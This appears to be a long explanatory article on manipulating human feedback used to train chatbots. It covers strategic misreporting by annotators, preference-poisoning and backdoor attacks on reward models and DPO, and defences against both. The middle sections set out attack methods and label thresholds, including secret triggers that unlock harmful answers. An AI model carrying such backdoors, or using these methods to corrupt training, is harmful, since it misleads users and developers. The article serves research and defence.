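The median, the middle value when the reports are in order, removes the incentive to exaggerate. With honest reports the median is 4, and it stays at 4 even if the annotator who wants 6 reports 16 or 1,000. That annotator can change it only by reporting less than 4, which moves it further from 6. Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that honesty is the best strategy under the median for anyone with preferences of this kind, whatever the others report.

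A drawback of the median is that it ignores how far an annotator's answer is from the middle. If the last annotator sincerely wanted 16, that answer would count no more than a 5. The median also does not correct for an unbalanced group. When three of five annotators want a political slant, the median has that slant, even if all five are honest.

### Can a click exaggerate?

In theory, ordinary RLHF resists exaggeration better than averaging numerical ratings does, because an annotator comparing two answers can only choose one and can't indicate how strongly they prefer it. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that ordinary RLHF is strategyproof if annotators always click the answer they prefer, without random error, and the model faces the same mix of questions in use as in training.

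Under these conditions, the trained model serves annotators just as well as a system that picks one of them at random for each question and follows that person's choice. If three of five annotators prefer A to B and the system picks each equally often, it gives A 60% of the time. Each annotator decides the answer a fifth of the time, so someone who prefers B does best by clicking B and has no way to exaggerate that preference.

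Annotators can exaggerate again if honest choices are noisy. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an annotator who slightly prefers A might choose it in 60% of similar comparisons. Choosing it every time makes them look certain and, in a group of five, raises A's overall share by 8 percentage points. Rating scales also bring back the incentive to exaggerate if the developer averages the ratings. On a seven-point scale, an annotator can raise the average by giving a 7 to an answer they think deserves a 5.

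The second condition matters because a chatbot can produce a huge number of answers beyond the two that an annotator saw, and the reward model has to rank them against each other. An and Du (2026) report in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell have shown that pooling annotators' comparisons to produce this ranking implicitly works like a Borda count. A Borda count is a voting rule in which an option earns a point for every rival that a voter ranks below it. It is easy to manipulate, because voters can lower a strong rival's score by pretending to prefer bad options to it.

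Kube and Puppe (2008), in *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?*, tested this in the laboratory with groups of three voters, who each assigned 4, 3, 2 and 1 points to four options. One voter wanted option *a* to win, liked option *b* second best, and knew the other two voters' preferences.

| Option | Points from the other two, if honest | Informed voter's honest points | Honest total | Informed voter's strategic points | New total |
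|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 5 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 9 |
| b | 7 | 3 | 10 | 1 | 8 |
| c | 6 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| d | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

With honest votes, option b wins. The informed voter makes option a win by ranking b last and d second. In a preference comparison, the equivalent is clicking d over b, although d is the worst option. The false click doesn't hurt the voter, because d has no chance of winning. It would hurt under Wojtowicz and colleagues' conditions, because the model would sometimes have to choose between d and b and would give d more often.

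### What a strategyproof method costs

Kleine Buening and colleagues study what happens when a developer estimates each annotator's preferences separately and then combines them. They call a method strategyproof if, for every annotator i and whatever the others report,

value to i of the model trained on i's honest answers ≥ value to i of the model trained on any other answers i could give

Both values are expected values. The condition concerns one annotator acting alone, so it doesn't rule out gains for a group that misreports together.

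They show that two existing methods for annotators with different tastes fail this test. In one of their examples, put here in everyday terms, one annotator cares only about brevity and another only about warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 for each quality. Answer B scores 0.75 for brevity and 0 for warmth. The developer adds up each answer's value to the two annotators and chooses A, by 1 to 0.75. Suppose the first annotator now pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like brevity. A seems worthless to them, so its total falls to 0.5 and B wins. The first annotator's benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the second's falls from 0.5 to 0.

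The damage can be much worse under a method called Pessimistic Social Welfare, where a single strategic annotator can destroy almost all of the model's value to the group by overstating a preference on something nobody cares about. Suppose nine annotators each value an accurate answer at 1, and a tenth, who dislikes its content, values it at −1. A useless answer full of emoji is worth 0 to everyone. The accurate answer should win by 8 to 0, but if the tenth annotator convinces the developer that they value emoji at 20, the useless answer wins.

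Annotators can make such a claim through their clicks. When someone always chooses the answer with emoji, the odds of that choice appear unlimited, and so does the estimated strength of their preference. Training one reward model on everyone's clicks limits this effect, because each annotator contributes only a share of them.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method (one that removes every incentive to misreport) gives k annotators at most 1/k of the benefit they could have had. The proof treats training as an election. By a classic theorem, a strategyproof voting rule either always follows the same voter or always chooses between the same two options. Suppose a rule always follows one of ten annotators, who values answer X at 1 and answer Y at 0.99, while the other nine value X at 0 and Y at 0.99. The rule picks X, worth 1 in total, over Y, worth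 9.9. A rule limited to two fixed options can do just as badly if both are poor.

Real disagreements may be milder than the theoretical worst case. Wojtowicz and colleagues measured how much benefit a strategyproof method would lose on four datasets of human choices, covering kidney allocation, food donations, the trolley problem and chatbot answers (the last with 2,387 annotators). Their method in effect follows a randomly chosen person. In theory it can also do arbitrarily badly when a few people care intensely about something and the majority weakly prefers the opposite. That pattern didn't occur in the four datasets, so the method lost only a limited part of the possible benefit.

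Kleine Buening and colleagues' own proposal accepts a small incentive to misreport in return for a better model. It applies the median to estimated preferences:

1. Estimate from each annotator's comparisons how much they value each feature of an answer, such as brevity or warmth.
2. Put a margin of uncertainty around each estimate.
3. For each feature, take the median across annotators. Because of the margins, this gives a range of possible medians.
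4. Rate every possible model by the worst result it could have within that range, and choose the one with the best rating.

With d features and n comparisons per annotator, the most anyone can gain by misreporting is roughly proportional to √(d/n), so quadrupling each person's comparisons roughly halves the possible gain. If all k annotators are honest, the model falls short of the best one by an amount that grows with √(d/k) + k√(d/n). The first term reflects the difference between the median and the mean, and it shrinks as annotators join. The second term grows as they join, unless each labels more. If the number of annotators doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second term constant, which is eight times as many in total.

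The guarantee also depends on strong assumptions. The developer must know the relevant features, and an answer's value to an annotator must be a weighted sum of them. Each annotator's comparisons must cover the whole range of ways the model could behave. Every feature must be adjustable without affecting the others, which isn't true of pairs such as brevity and thoroughness. The developer must also know who gave which label, and some public datasets don't record that.

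*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) also gives up strict strategyproofness and instead limits how much annotators can gain by misreporting their preferences. In its model, each group of annotators cares only about how often the chatbot gives the group's favourite answer. A group then does best by naming that favourite truthfully, though it may still gain by misreporting the rest of its ranking.

### Do these theorems describe real annotators?

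The theorems assume that annotators know how the developer combines their answers and can work out which false answer would help them most, but people in experiments often can't or don't work this out. In Kube and Puppe's study of 144 people, 75% of voters who knew only their own preferences voted sincerely, compared with 31% of those who also knew the others' preferences. Even informed voters who could see the other votes before casting their own took only about half of their opportunities to change the winner.

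Puppe and Rollmann had groups of five people divide a budget among three projects. When the result was the mean of their votes, participants voted for extreme allocations if the best strategy was easy to see. A version of the median, adjusted to fit the budget, produced more honest votes and better results for the group. In some rounds a participant could have gained by misreporting under this rule too, but the calculation was difficult and nobody managed it.

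Commercial annotators usually know less than these participants did, and many don't know who the client is. This makes it hard for them to bury a strong rival, as the informed voter did with option b. It does much less to prevent crude steering, because an annotator who wants chatbots to support rent control can always click the answer that supports it, whoever the client is and whatever the formula. An annotator's influence is usually small, which may be the main reason not to bother, but a specialist who labels a whole topic alone has much more. The developer would have to pay several specialists to label the same topic before the rule could help, because the median of one person's answers is that person's answer.

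The theorems also define honesty differently from most annotation instructions. For Kleine Buening and colleagues, annotators are honest when their clicks reflect what they want the model to do. If an annotator is asked which of two answers about rent control is more accurate, and picks the less accurate one because they want chatbots to give it, their response is false but counts as honest under this definition. A strategyproof rule therefore suits annotators who have authority to decide how the model behaves, but it gives them no reason to tell the truth about facts. Peer prediction doesn't remove this problem, because an annotator paid for matching others still has a stake in what the model says. On questions of fact, the developer needs a way to check the answers against the evidence.

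## Has anyone sabotaged AI feedback, and how much damage could they do?

One contractor has described sabotaging training data, but the account doesn't show how common this is or whether it changed any model. In experiments, attackers have succeeded by changing as little as 0.3% of the labels, but only when they could see the whole dataset and pick which labels to change. Annotators can't normally do that. But on some projects they write the prompts as well as judging the answers, which also lets them do a lot of damage with a few labels.

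### One contractor's account

The contractor who told Cox they deliberately chose the worst output had at first felt guilty about "this kind of work." The phrase could refer to training AI or to sabotaging it, so the motive isn't clear. IBTimes Australia also quotes the contractor as saying "it does feel like I'm getting paid to make AI worse."

The account is evidence that at least one paid annotator claims to do this, though anonymous sources can exaggerate. It doesn't show how many labels the contractor reversed, whether the vendor's checks caught any, or whether a developer trained on the rest.

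The contractor doubted that it made much difference, and a simple calculation supports this for broad damage. Suppose 300 annotators label equal numbers of comparisons, and one of them answers half at random and reverses their honest judgment on the other half. On questions where honest annotators choose the better answer 80% of the time, this person chooses it 35% of the time. The better answer's overall share falls from 80% to 79.85%.

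### Trolls in public feedback

Some chatbots also learn from their users, who don't have to pass an entry test and have no pay to lose. Meta released a chatbot for this purpose in 2022, described in *BlenderBot 3* (2022). In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) report that crowdworkers rated 31% of its users' messages as poor, meaning off topic, nonsensical, rude or otherwise bad. The crowdworkers rated 42% of the poor messages, or about 13% of all messages, as rude or inappropriate.

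These are chat messages, not ratings of the chatbot's answers, and someone who swears at a chatbot may not intend to corrupt its training. The figure is also four years old and comes from American users of one chatbot. It can't be used as an estimate for paid annotators, but it suggests that developers who train models on data from the public should expect some bad faith. The BlenderBot team planned to filter the data by user before further training.

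### Three kinds of attacker

A resentful employee, an organised group and an outsider who takes the job in order to attack a model differ in their access and goals.

| Attacker | Access | Labels they control | Likely aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone resentful worker | Whatever tasks the vendor assigns | About 0.3% on a project with 300 equal annotators | General damage |
| Coordinated group | The same, but members can agree on a topic and a direction | Nearly 6% for four people out of 70 | A chosen topic or answer |
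| Outsider who gets hired | Can look for projects where annotators write prompts or answers | Depends on how many accounts they can open, buy or bribe | A specific behaviour they can exploit later |

The figure for the group comes from Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*. They note that only 70 annotators produced the roughly 330,000 question-and-answer pairs in one public safety dataset, so four of them could corrupt nearly 6% of it. An outsider could join through a crowdwork site or an outsourcing firm, or pay existing annotators to submit false labels. But the researchers call practical exploitation an open research question. Their experiments, like the others below, simulate attackers by altering existing data.

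### Early experiments

Much of this research concerns backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a particular word or phrase, called the trigger. The model otherwise behaves normally, so ordinary tests don't reveal the backdoor.

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, imagined a malicious annotator who writes prompts containing a trigger and then marks the more harmful answer as better. They used Anthropic's harmlessness data, in which the same person wrote the prompt and judged the answers. With 0.5% of the comparisons (212) corrupted, the reward model scored the safer answer higher only 44% of the time when the trigger was present, down from 75%. Without the trigger, its accuracy held up even at 10% corruption.

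Misleading the chatbot itself took about ten times as many bad labels. For models of up to 13 billion parameters, the attacker had to corrupt around 5% of the data for the backdoor to survive the last stage of RLHF, when the attacker can no longer choose what the reward model scores. Fewer bad labels were enough when the attack covered only one harmful topic or the developer trained for longer.

Wu and colleagues studied a different attacker, who can't write prompts or answers but knows the dataset and picks which labels to reverse in order to promote or demote one particular answer. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on about 30,000 safety comparisons. Reversing 0.3% of the labels, about 90, nearly always moved the targeted answer to where the attacker wanted it. They then trained a chatbot with a corrupted reward model. Reversing 1% of the labels raised how often the chatbot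 favoured the attacker's answer from less than 1% of the time to 93%.

The attack needed so few labels partly because this dataset repeats similar answers many times, so a few dozen labels determine how the reward model scores all of them. In simulated robot control, the same attack reached only just over 50% success on two of the three tasks, even with 10% of the labels reversed. The language model results come from a single run.

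### What the experiments from 2025 and 2026 add

In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2026) asked how few labels an attacker needs to reverse. The annotator in their scenario can see the whole dataset but can only reverse labels. They started from RLHFPoison, a 2024 attack that makes a chatbot write longer answers. Reversing 5% of the labels in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset made three models' answers 55% to 163% longer.

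They then looked for smaller sets of reversals that should produce the same reward model. These exist because the reward model represents each answer by a limited number of features, and training depends on the totals of those features across all the labels. Two sets of reversals that change the totals by the same amounts therefore have the same effect. The more comparisons there are for each feature, the more sets the attacker can choose from, and the fewer reversals the attack is likely to need.

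The saving grew with the size of the dataset. On HH-RLHF, which has 160,800 comparisons, the attacker needed 20% to 30% fewer reversals, though the effect also weakened, leaving answers 27% to 127% longer. On a dataset half that size, the saving was 8% to 13%, with little overall loss of effect. There was no saving on a dataset of 3,820 comparisons, which had fewer comparisons than the models had features after the researchers set some aside for testing. Kusaka and colleagues acknowledge that their theory assumes an attacker who knows exactly how the reward model works.

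The number of reversals also has a lower limit, which Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, derived for DPO on a simplified model:

reversals needed ≥ G / (2b)

Here G measures how strongly the honest data would pull the model away from the attacker's target, and b is a DPO setting that scales the effect of each label. One reversal can shift the pull by at most 2b. If b is 0.1 and G is 50, the attacker needs at least 250 reversals, and perhaps many more. G is a sum over all the honest comparisons, so doubling the amount of similar data roughly doubles the minimum number of reversals. Yang and colleagues also give tests that can prove no attack of a given size will work on a particular dataset.

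That result supports the common belief that a large dataset dilutes a few bad labels. But *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Souly and colleagues in which the number of malicious examples mattered more than their share. Both can be true, because honest labels dilute false ones only on questions that both cover. Nobody else's prompts contain an attacker's secret trigger, so the attacker supplies all the labels on it, however large the dataset is. A backdoor is an extreme version of the earlier example in which 100 labels cover a whole topic.

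Hillel and colleagues studied what an ordinary user could do just by writing prompts and voting answers up or down. After a few hundred such interactions, a 7-billion-parameter model began to assert false facts, repeat invented financial news and write insecure code. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed. The poisoned examples made up 10% of a training set of 2,000, a far larger share than any real user would have. If the effect depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share, 200 might still be enough in a much larger set, but this experiment didn't test that.

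In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether attacks survive the whole training process. They trained models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters first to imitate written answers and then on preference comparisons. An attack on the imitation stage alone worked at first, but clean preference training afterwards reduced its success to nearly zero. Under DPO, an attack on the comparisons alone had to poison 2% of them to succeed every time. When training used a separate reward model, poisoning even 5% achieved little.

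Attacks on both stages were much stronger than attacks on one. The DPO attack succeeded nearly every time when it corrupted 0.5% of the examples that teach the model to refuse harmful requests (about 22 examples) and 1% of the comparisons. Attacking both stages also made the reward-model attack work. A developer who tests each stage separately could therefore wrongly conclude that the training is safe. This is a practical concern for vendors whose annotators both write and compare answers.

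Sanderson and colleagues' result for the reward model is hard to reconcile with Rando and Tramèr's, where corrupting 5% of the data was enough. In their main experiments, Rando and Tramèr also used the corrupted data in the imitation stage, which may have helped the attack, although they report that it also works when that stage is clean.

Other recent work casts doubt on any single threshold. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 10% of the preference pairs favoured answers with a negative view of AI. The models learned that preference on nearly all of the corrupted pairs, but it carried over only partly to new prompts. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) tested malicious examples that the model was trained to imitate. It kept their number fixed and changed only which ones the attacker used, and the attack's success rate ranged from 3% to 80%. In Rando and Tramèr's study, which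 used comparisons instead, picking the most harmful ones worked hardly any better than picking at random.

### Would a real attacker have these advantages?

| Experiment | Sees the whole dataset and picks labels | Writes prompts | Share of preference data changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Yes | No | 0.3% | Reward model promotes the chosen answer |
| Kusaka and colleagues | Yes | No | 3.5% to 5% | Chatbot writes longer answers |
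| Sanderson and colleagues, DPO | No | Yes | 2% | Trigger unlocks harmful answers |
| Sanderson and colleagues, reward model | No | Yes | 5% | Little effect |
| Rando and Tramèr | No | Yes | About 5% | Trigger unlocks harmful answers |
| Hillel and colleagues | No | Yes | 10% | Chatbot repeats false claims |

Annotators see only the tasks on their own screen, not the whole dataset. Someone who stole the data or an insider at the vendor could see the rest, but they would be a different kind of attacker. Wu and colleagues tested attackers who knew only part of the data, and success fell fairly slowly as they knew less. Those tests used simulated robots and video games, so the results may not apply to chatbots.

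*Choosing which labels to change.* If an attack requires changing 90 particular labels and the vendor assigns comparisons at random, four annotators out of 70 would expect to get only about five of them. They might manage with substitutes if the dataset repeats similar answers, but they couldn't carry out the attack as designed. Comparing the 6% of labels that four people could corrupt with the 0.3% that an attack needed is therefore misleading, because the 0.3% was carefully selected from the whole dataset and the four people can change only the labels they happen to be assigned.

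Rando and Tramèr's attack assumes that annotators write their own prompts, which is realistic for some projects. Annotators for Llama 2 and Anthropic's dataset did so, which let them choose what their labels were about. The attack also requires the developer to reuse those prompts in the last stage of training. A developer could block it by using different prompts in that stage, or make it harder by having one person write the prompt and another judge the answers. Rando and Tramèr note that Anthropic's researchers didn't try that split because they were getting good results with one annotator per prompt.

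*Getting past review.* Gold questions would stop a saboteur who reversed every answer, but not one who reversed a few. Someone who reverses 5% of their answers averages 95% on gold questions, well above an 80% pass mark. They can score even higher by answering honestly whenever a question looks like a test. Wu and colleagues add that manual review can't reliably identify false labels, because people have unusual preferences. That is true of matters of taste, but a label that marks instructions for a crime as the harmless option is much easier to spot if a second person reads it.

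None of these experiments used a model close in size to today's leading chatbots. Rando and Tramèr saw no clear difference between models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, but that is weak evidence about much larger ones.

### Limits on each person's share

Wu and colleagues recommend having many annotators each label a small fraction of the data. A limit on each annotator's share works best when it applies to each topic as well as to the whole dataset. If no one may label more than 5% of the comparisons on a topic, reversing an 80–20 majority takes eight people who always choose the less popular answer, while reversing a 55–45 majority takes only two.

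They also recommend collecting several labels per comparison and taking the majority. This protects clear questions much better than contested ones. Suppose four of 70 annotators are saboteurs. With one label per comparison, they corrupt 5.7% of the comparisons on which all honest annotators agree. With three labels from different people, they have a majority on only 0.7%. But on questions that split honest annotators 80–20, a single saboteur can decide the vote whenever the two honest annotators disagree. Overall, the saboteurs lower the better answer's share on these questions by four to five percentage points, with or without voting.

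Both measures fail against an attacker who controls many accounts. They are also hard to apply in specialist fields, where a vendor may have only two or three qualified people. A limit per topic also requires the vendor to guess in advance which topics someone might attack, and no one would think to list a secret trigger.

### Records and vetting

If the developer knows who gave each label, it can remove all of a saboteur's labels after discovering some of them, and can compare a suspicious label with that person's other answers. Neither is possible with HelpSteer2, because it doesn't identify its annotators.

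Ju and colleagues measured how much such records help. They trained a small model to tell safe messages from unsafe ones, using labels from simulated users, half of whom were trolls who reversed 80% of their labels. The model misclassified 31% of test messages, compared with 4% when all users were honest. Removing individual labels that looked wrong reduced the error rate to 19%. Removing all labels from users who looked suspicious reduced it only to 23%, because this also discarded the trolls' correct labels. Removing the worst users and then the suspicious labels of the rest reduced it to 12%, compared with the 8% possible with perfect knowledge of the trolls.

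The same method backfired against trolls who submitted only hard-to-recognise unsafe messages and always labelled them safe. Errors rose from 21% without a filter to 28% with the combined filter, and to 38% when the filter removed whole users. The filter relies on a model trained on the same corrupted data, which contained no correctly labelled examples of such messages. A careful saboteur might well resemble these trolls more than the random kind.

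Vetting workers through identity checks and work histories makes it harder for an outsider to open ten accounts, though the outsider may be able to buy verified ones. Because vetting happens before the labelling starts, it can't do much about a resentful worker, who may have been honest when hired, or an honest worker who later takes a bribe.

### Training methods that tolerate corrupted labels

A developer can also accept that some labels are false and try to limit their effect. Wu and colleagues tested several general-purpose defences, which remove unusual data, remove labels that the model finds hard to fit, or add randomness to training. None made a significant difference in the language model experiment, even with only 0.3% of the labels reversed. Adding randomness did better on product recommendations. With 10% of the labels reversed, it cut the attack's success rate from 100% to about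 60% for promoting a product and about 40% for demoting one.

In October 2026 Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, proposed a defence designed for deliberate reversals. It doesn't try to find the false labels. The developer first decides on K, the largest number of reversals it wants to guard against. It then does the following:

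1. Calculate for each comparison how far a reversed label could shift the training. This depends on how different the two answers are, not on which one the annotator chose, so an attacker can't change it by reversing the label.
2. Remove the K comparisons with the largest possible shifts.
3. Train with DPO on the rest.

In an invented example, a dataset has 10,000 comparisons and K is 100. The 100 most influential comparisons could each shift the training by 0.15 on average, and the others by at most 0.10. Without the defence, an attacker who reverses the top 100 shifts the average by up to 100 × 0.15 / 10,000 = 0.0015. With the defence, an attacker who reverses 100 of the remaining 9,900 shifts it by at most 100 × 0.10 / 9,900 = 0.0010.

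But removing 100 comparisons also shifts the training, because most or all of them were honest. This shift is at most (100 × 0.10 + 100 × 0.15) / 10,000 = 0.0025 by Yang and colleagues' formula. If it came near that limit, the defence would do more harm than the attack. Their general bound on the total error is always larger than the maximum error that K reversals can cause in undefended DPO. The method therefore helps only when the model would learn much the same from the removed comparisons as from those that remain. Their experiments fit this, as removal helped most when the reversals were concentrated on influential comparisons. A gentler version keeps all the comparisons and gives the influential ones less weight.

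The guarantee also depends on K, and it fails if the attacker reverses more labels than the developer allowed for. If there is no attack, the developer has thrown away good data. The proof covers only simplified models with a fixed set of features. For anything closer to a real chatbot, Yang and colleagues report only preliminary tests on small models.

### A small set of trusted labels

All of these defences weaken when many annotators are dishonest. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) showed in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* that a buyer can get good results even when most annotators are dishonest and work together, as long as the buyer rates a few items itself. In their setting, annotators rate individual items, such as written answers, and the buyer wants to keep the best ones.

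The method relies on honest annotators roughly agreeing with one another:

1. The buyer assigns items to annotators at random and collects their ratings.
2. An algorithm looks for large groups of annotators whose ratings follow the same pattern. Two annotators may have no items in common, so it uses the pattern of the whole table of ratings. If at least 20% of the annotators are honest, they form one such group, and there can be at most five separate groups of that size.
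3. The buyer rates a small random sample of items and keeps the selection favoured by the annotators who fit those ratings best.

When honest annotators are a minority, the buyer needs its own ratings to identify them. Suppose 40 of 100 annotators are honest, 40 conspire to recommend bad medical advice, and 20 answer at random. The annotators' ratings would show two internally consistent groups of 40, and the buyer couldn't tell from those ratings alone which group is honest.

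Let α be the share of honest annotators, t the share of items the buyer wants to keep, and ε the loss of quality it will accept, on a scale from 0 to 1. With 99% probability, the average quality of the chosen items is within ε of the best possible selection if the numbers of ratings are at least proportional to these:

ratings per annotator: 1 / (t × α³ × ε⁴)

ratings by the buyer: log(1 / (α × t × ε)) / (t × ε²)

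Neither number grows with the size of the dataset when there are as many annotators as items, so a buyer with a million items needs no more ratings of its own than one with ten thousand. If the share of honest annotators, α, halves, each annotator has to rate eight times as many items, while the buyer's own work hardly increases.

The guarantee has three main assumptions, and commercial annotation can violate each of them:

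- **Honest annotators make independent errors.** If they are all in a hurry and all favour long answers, their shared mistakes look like agreement.
- **Honest annotators roughly agree with the buyer about which items are better.** This is reasonable for medical facts. On political questions, the buyer's sample would pick out the annotators who share its politics and treat the others as dishonest.
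- **The buyer assigns items at random.** A vendor that sends all the cardiology questions to its one cardiologist can't do this.

An attack on a small topic can also stay within the permitted loss. If answers about vaccines fill 1% of the places in the buyer's selection, a group that gets bad answers into all of those places lowers the selection's average quality by at most 0.01, which a guarantee with an ε of 0.1 doesn't rule out. Tightening ε to 0.01 would multiply the number of ratings needed from each annotator by 10,000 and the number needed from the buyer by more than 100. Checking the vaccine questions separately would cost the buyer far less, but the buyer would have to know that someone might attack that topic.

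## Can an annotator's motive be read from their answers?

An annotator's motive usually can't be read from their answers. Answers can show that someone is guessing, or that several people are following the same rule, but most patterns fit more than one motive. An annotator who contradicts the majority on half the questions could be guessing, holding a minority view or lying. A vendor that misjudges the motive may remove honest people and keep dishonest ones. Changing the pay, the checks or how the answers are used can reveal more, though mostly about groups rather than individuals.

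### Sorting a thousand workers by their answers

For *Understanding Malicious Behavior in Crowdsourcing Platforms* (2015), Gadiraju, Kawase and colleagues paid 1,000 workers on the crowdwork platform CrowdFlower $0.20 each to answer 34 survey questions about their background and recent tasks. Workers had unlimited time, and the 686 who left feedback rated the instructions 4.1 out of 5 and the pay 3.8. Time pressure and unclear instructions are therefore less likely to explain bad answers here than on many commercial projects.

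The survey included two simple attention checks, and 432 people failed at least one while 568 passed both. Only 335 of those who passed both also answered everything else perfectly. Five experts read the answers of the other 665 people (the 432 who had failed a check and 233 who had passed both) and sorted these people into five types, with some fitting two.

| Type | What they did | How common they were |
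|---|---|---|
| Fast deceivers | Typed gibberish, or pasted the same text into unrelated questions | Nearly 60% of those who failed a check |
| Rule breakers | Ignored part of an instruction, for example by giving too few keywords | About 65% of the 233 |
| Smart deceivers | Followed the format but wrote nonsense, such as "one, two, three" as keywords | About 13% of the 665, and over 20% of the 233 |
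| Gold standard preys | Gave valid answers but failed a check | Over 6% of the 665 |
| Ineligible workers | Took part without meeting the stated conditions | About 2.5% of the 665 |

Over 20% of 233 is at least 47 people, or about 8% of everyone who passed both checks. A vendor relying on those checks would have taken them for honest workers.

Fast deceivers who don't try to hide what they are doing fit the definition of careless annotators, and smart deceivers fit the definition of self-interested ones. None of the types is ideological or adversarial, but a survey about crowdwork gives people little to steer or damage.

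The experts' classifications agreed almost perfectly, scoring 0.94 on a scale where 1 is full agreement. They saw the same thing in the answers, but they could still have been wrong about the reasons. Gadiraju and colleagues acknowledge that "there is no way to learn about the real intentions of a worker" from the response alone. Someone who enters "yes, no, please" as keywords may be cheating, or may not know enough English to understand the question.

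Their "maliciousness" score has the same limitation. It is the share of a person's answers to seven open-ended questions that experts found unacceptable, whatever the cause. People with higher scores tended to give their first bad answer sooner, and the researchers suggest excluding workers who give bad answers early. But some of this pattern follows from how the score is calculated. A score above 0.8 means at least six of the seven answers were bad, so if the first was acceptable, the second must have been bad.

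Completion times add some information. Fast deceivers finished soonest, and smart deceivers took longer. Among people who failed a check, those who otherwise gave valid answers took the longest, so it may be worth reviewing a slow worker's answers before the vendor discards them over one failed check.

### Random errors and adversarial patterns

In *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman (2017) try to find bad workers from their labels alone. They call workers honest if their errors follow a probabilistic rule, such as being wrong on a random 20% of tasks. Workers whose labels follow any other rule count as adversarial even if they mean no harm, including those who always click "yes" to save time.

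Their method penalises disagreement, using only the tasks on which annotators gave different labels. On each of these tasks, each of the two labels carries a penalty of 1, split equally among the annotators who chose it. If four annotators choose A and one chooses B, the four get 0.25 each and the fifth gets 1. An annotator's score is their average penalty over the disputed tasks, and those with the highest scores are the suspects.

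The method assumes that each task has two possible labels, one of them correct. For matters of opinion, it treats the majority view as correct. It also assumes that most workers are honest and that honest workers are right more often than wrong. On five real datasets, removing up to ten suspected workers improved the accuracy of six ways of combining labels by 9.8% on average.

Identifying an outlier is easier than explaining why they disagree with the other annotators. Suppose four annotators are always right, and a fifth labels the same 100 tasks by flipping a coin. The fifth disagrees with the others on about 50 tasks and gets a penalty of 1 on each, so their average penalty over those tasks is 1. A saboteur who reversed all 100 labels would also average 1.

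Jagabathula and colleagues have a second version that adds penalties up instead of averaging them. In each dispute, it gives the whole penalty to one person on each side, and it spreads these penalties as evenly as it can. The coin-flipper would score about 50 and the saboteur 100, but a saboteur who reversed only half the labels would also score 50.

They designed the second version to resist groups. In an example of the kind they describe, 100 honest and perfectly accurate workers each label five of 100 tasks, so every task gets five honest labels. Six colluders then label every task wrongly. The colluders are less than 6% of the workforce but a majority on every task. Under the averaging version, each honest worker scores 0.20 and each colluder 0.17, so the vendor would remove honest people first. Under the second version, honest workers can score as little as 1 each, while the colluders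 share 100 penalties, about 17 each. However, this version also counts against honest people who label many disputed tasks.

No such method can catch a group of adversaries that is careful enough. The researchers prove that when honest workers are perfectly reliable, any number of adversaries can make themselves indistinguishable from the same number of honest workers.

Simple rules of thumb can also be badly wrong. A vendor that removes everyone who gives the same label to every task might remove accurate annotators. If 90% of the messages in a safety project are safe, an annotator who correctly labels five randomly chosen messages has a 59% chance of answering "safe" every time.

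Scores far below chance are more informative. On 20 gold questions with two options each, an annotator guessing at random gets four or fewer right only about 0.6% of the time. Someone who scores that low is probably following a rule that leads to the wrong answer. They may be reversing their judgments on purpose, misreading which end of the scale means "better", or using a shortcut that fails on those questions. The vendor could explain the scale again and see whether the score improves.

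### People with no settled preference

Gadiraju and colleagues recommend catching smart deceivers by asking the same question again in different words and comparing the answers. Ghafouri and colleagues also look for contradictory answers, but treat them as a possible sign that the person had no preference to report.

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many survey respondents who answered the same political question months apart gave almost unrelated answers. People without an opinion may answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Others form an opinion on the spot from whatever stands out in the question, so a change of wording can change the answer. Neither group is lazy or hostile, and the vendor can't fix the problem by paying them more or watching them more closely.

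In PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which one person rated the same answer to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They attributed 25 to having no preference and 14 to preferences formed on the spot. Four looked like confusion or inattention, and one like a real but still unsettled view. One annotator gave the same friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

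The researchers inferred these explanations from the content. They reason that nobody's real preference could range from 10 to 100 on a greeting, but careless clicking would produce the same scores. They reply that such contradictions persist among people who pass attention checks. That is weaker support than it sounds, because dozens of Gadiraju's smart deceivers had also passed attention checks.

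Carelessness is a less convincing explanation for the effects of wording. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of each of 150 chatbot prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs of prompts that they judged to be essentially the same request. On two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives, 5% of people gave scores more than 30 points apart. On two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, 24% did, and one person rated them 100 and 0.

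People who moved the slider at random would score the two prompts in a pair more than 30 points apart about half the time. Only 5% did so on the Goldman Sachs pair, which suggests that at most about one person in ten was answering at random, too few to explain the 24%. The average score also fell by 15 points from one reactor prompt to the other, and random answers would not favour one wording. Some people may still have skimmed the technical prompts, or seen a real difference between them.

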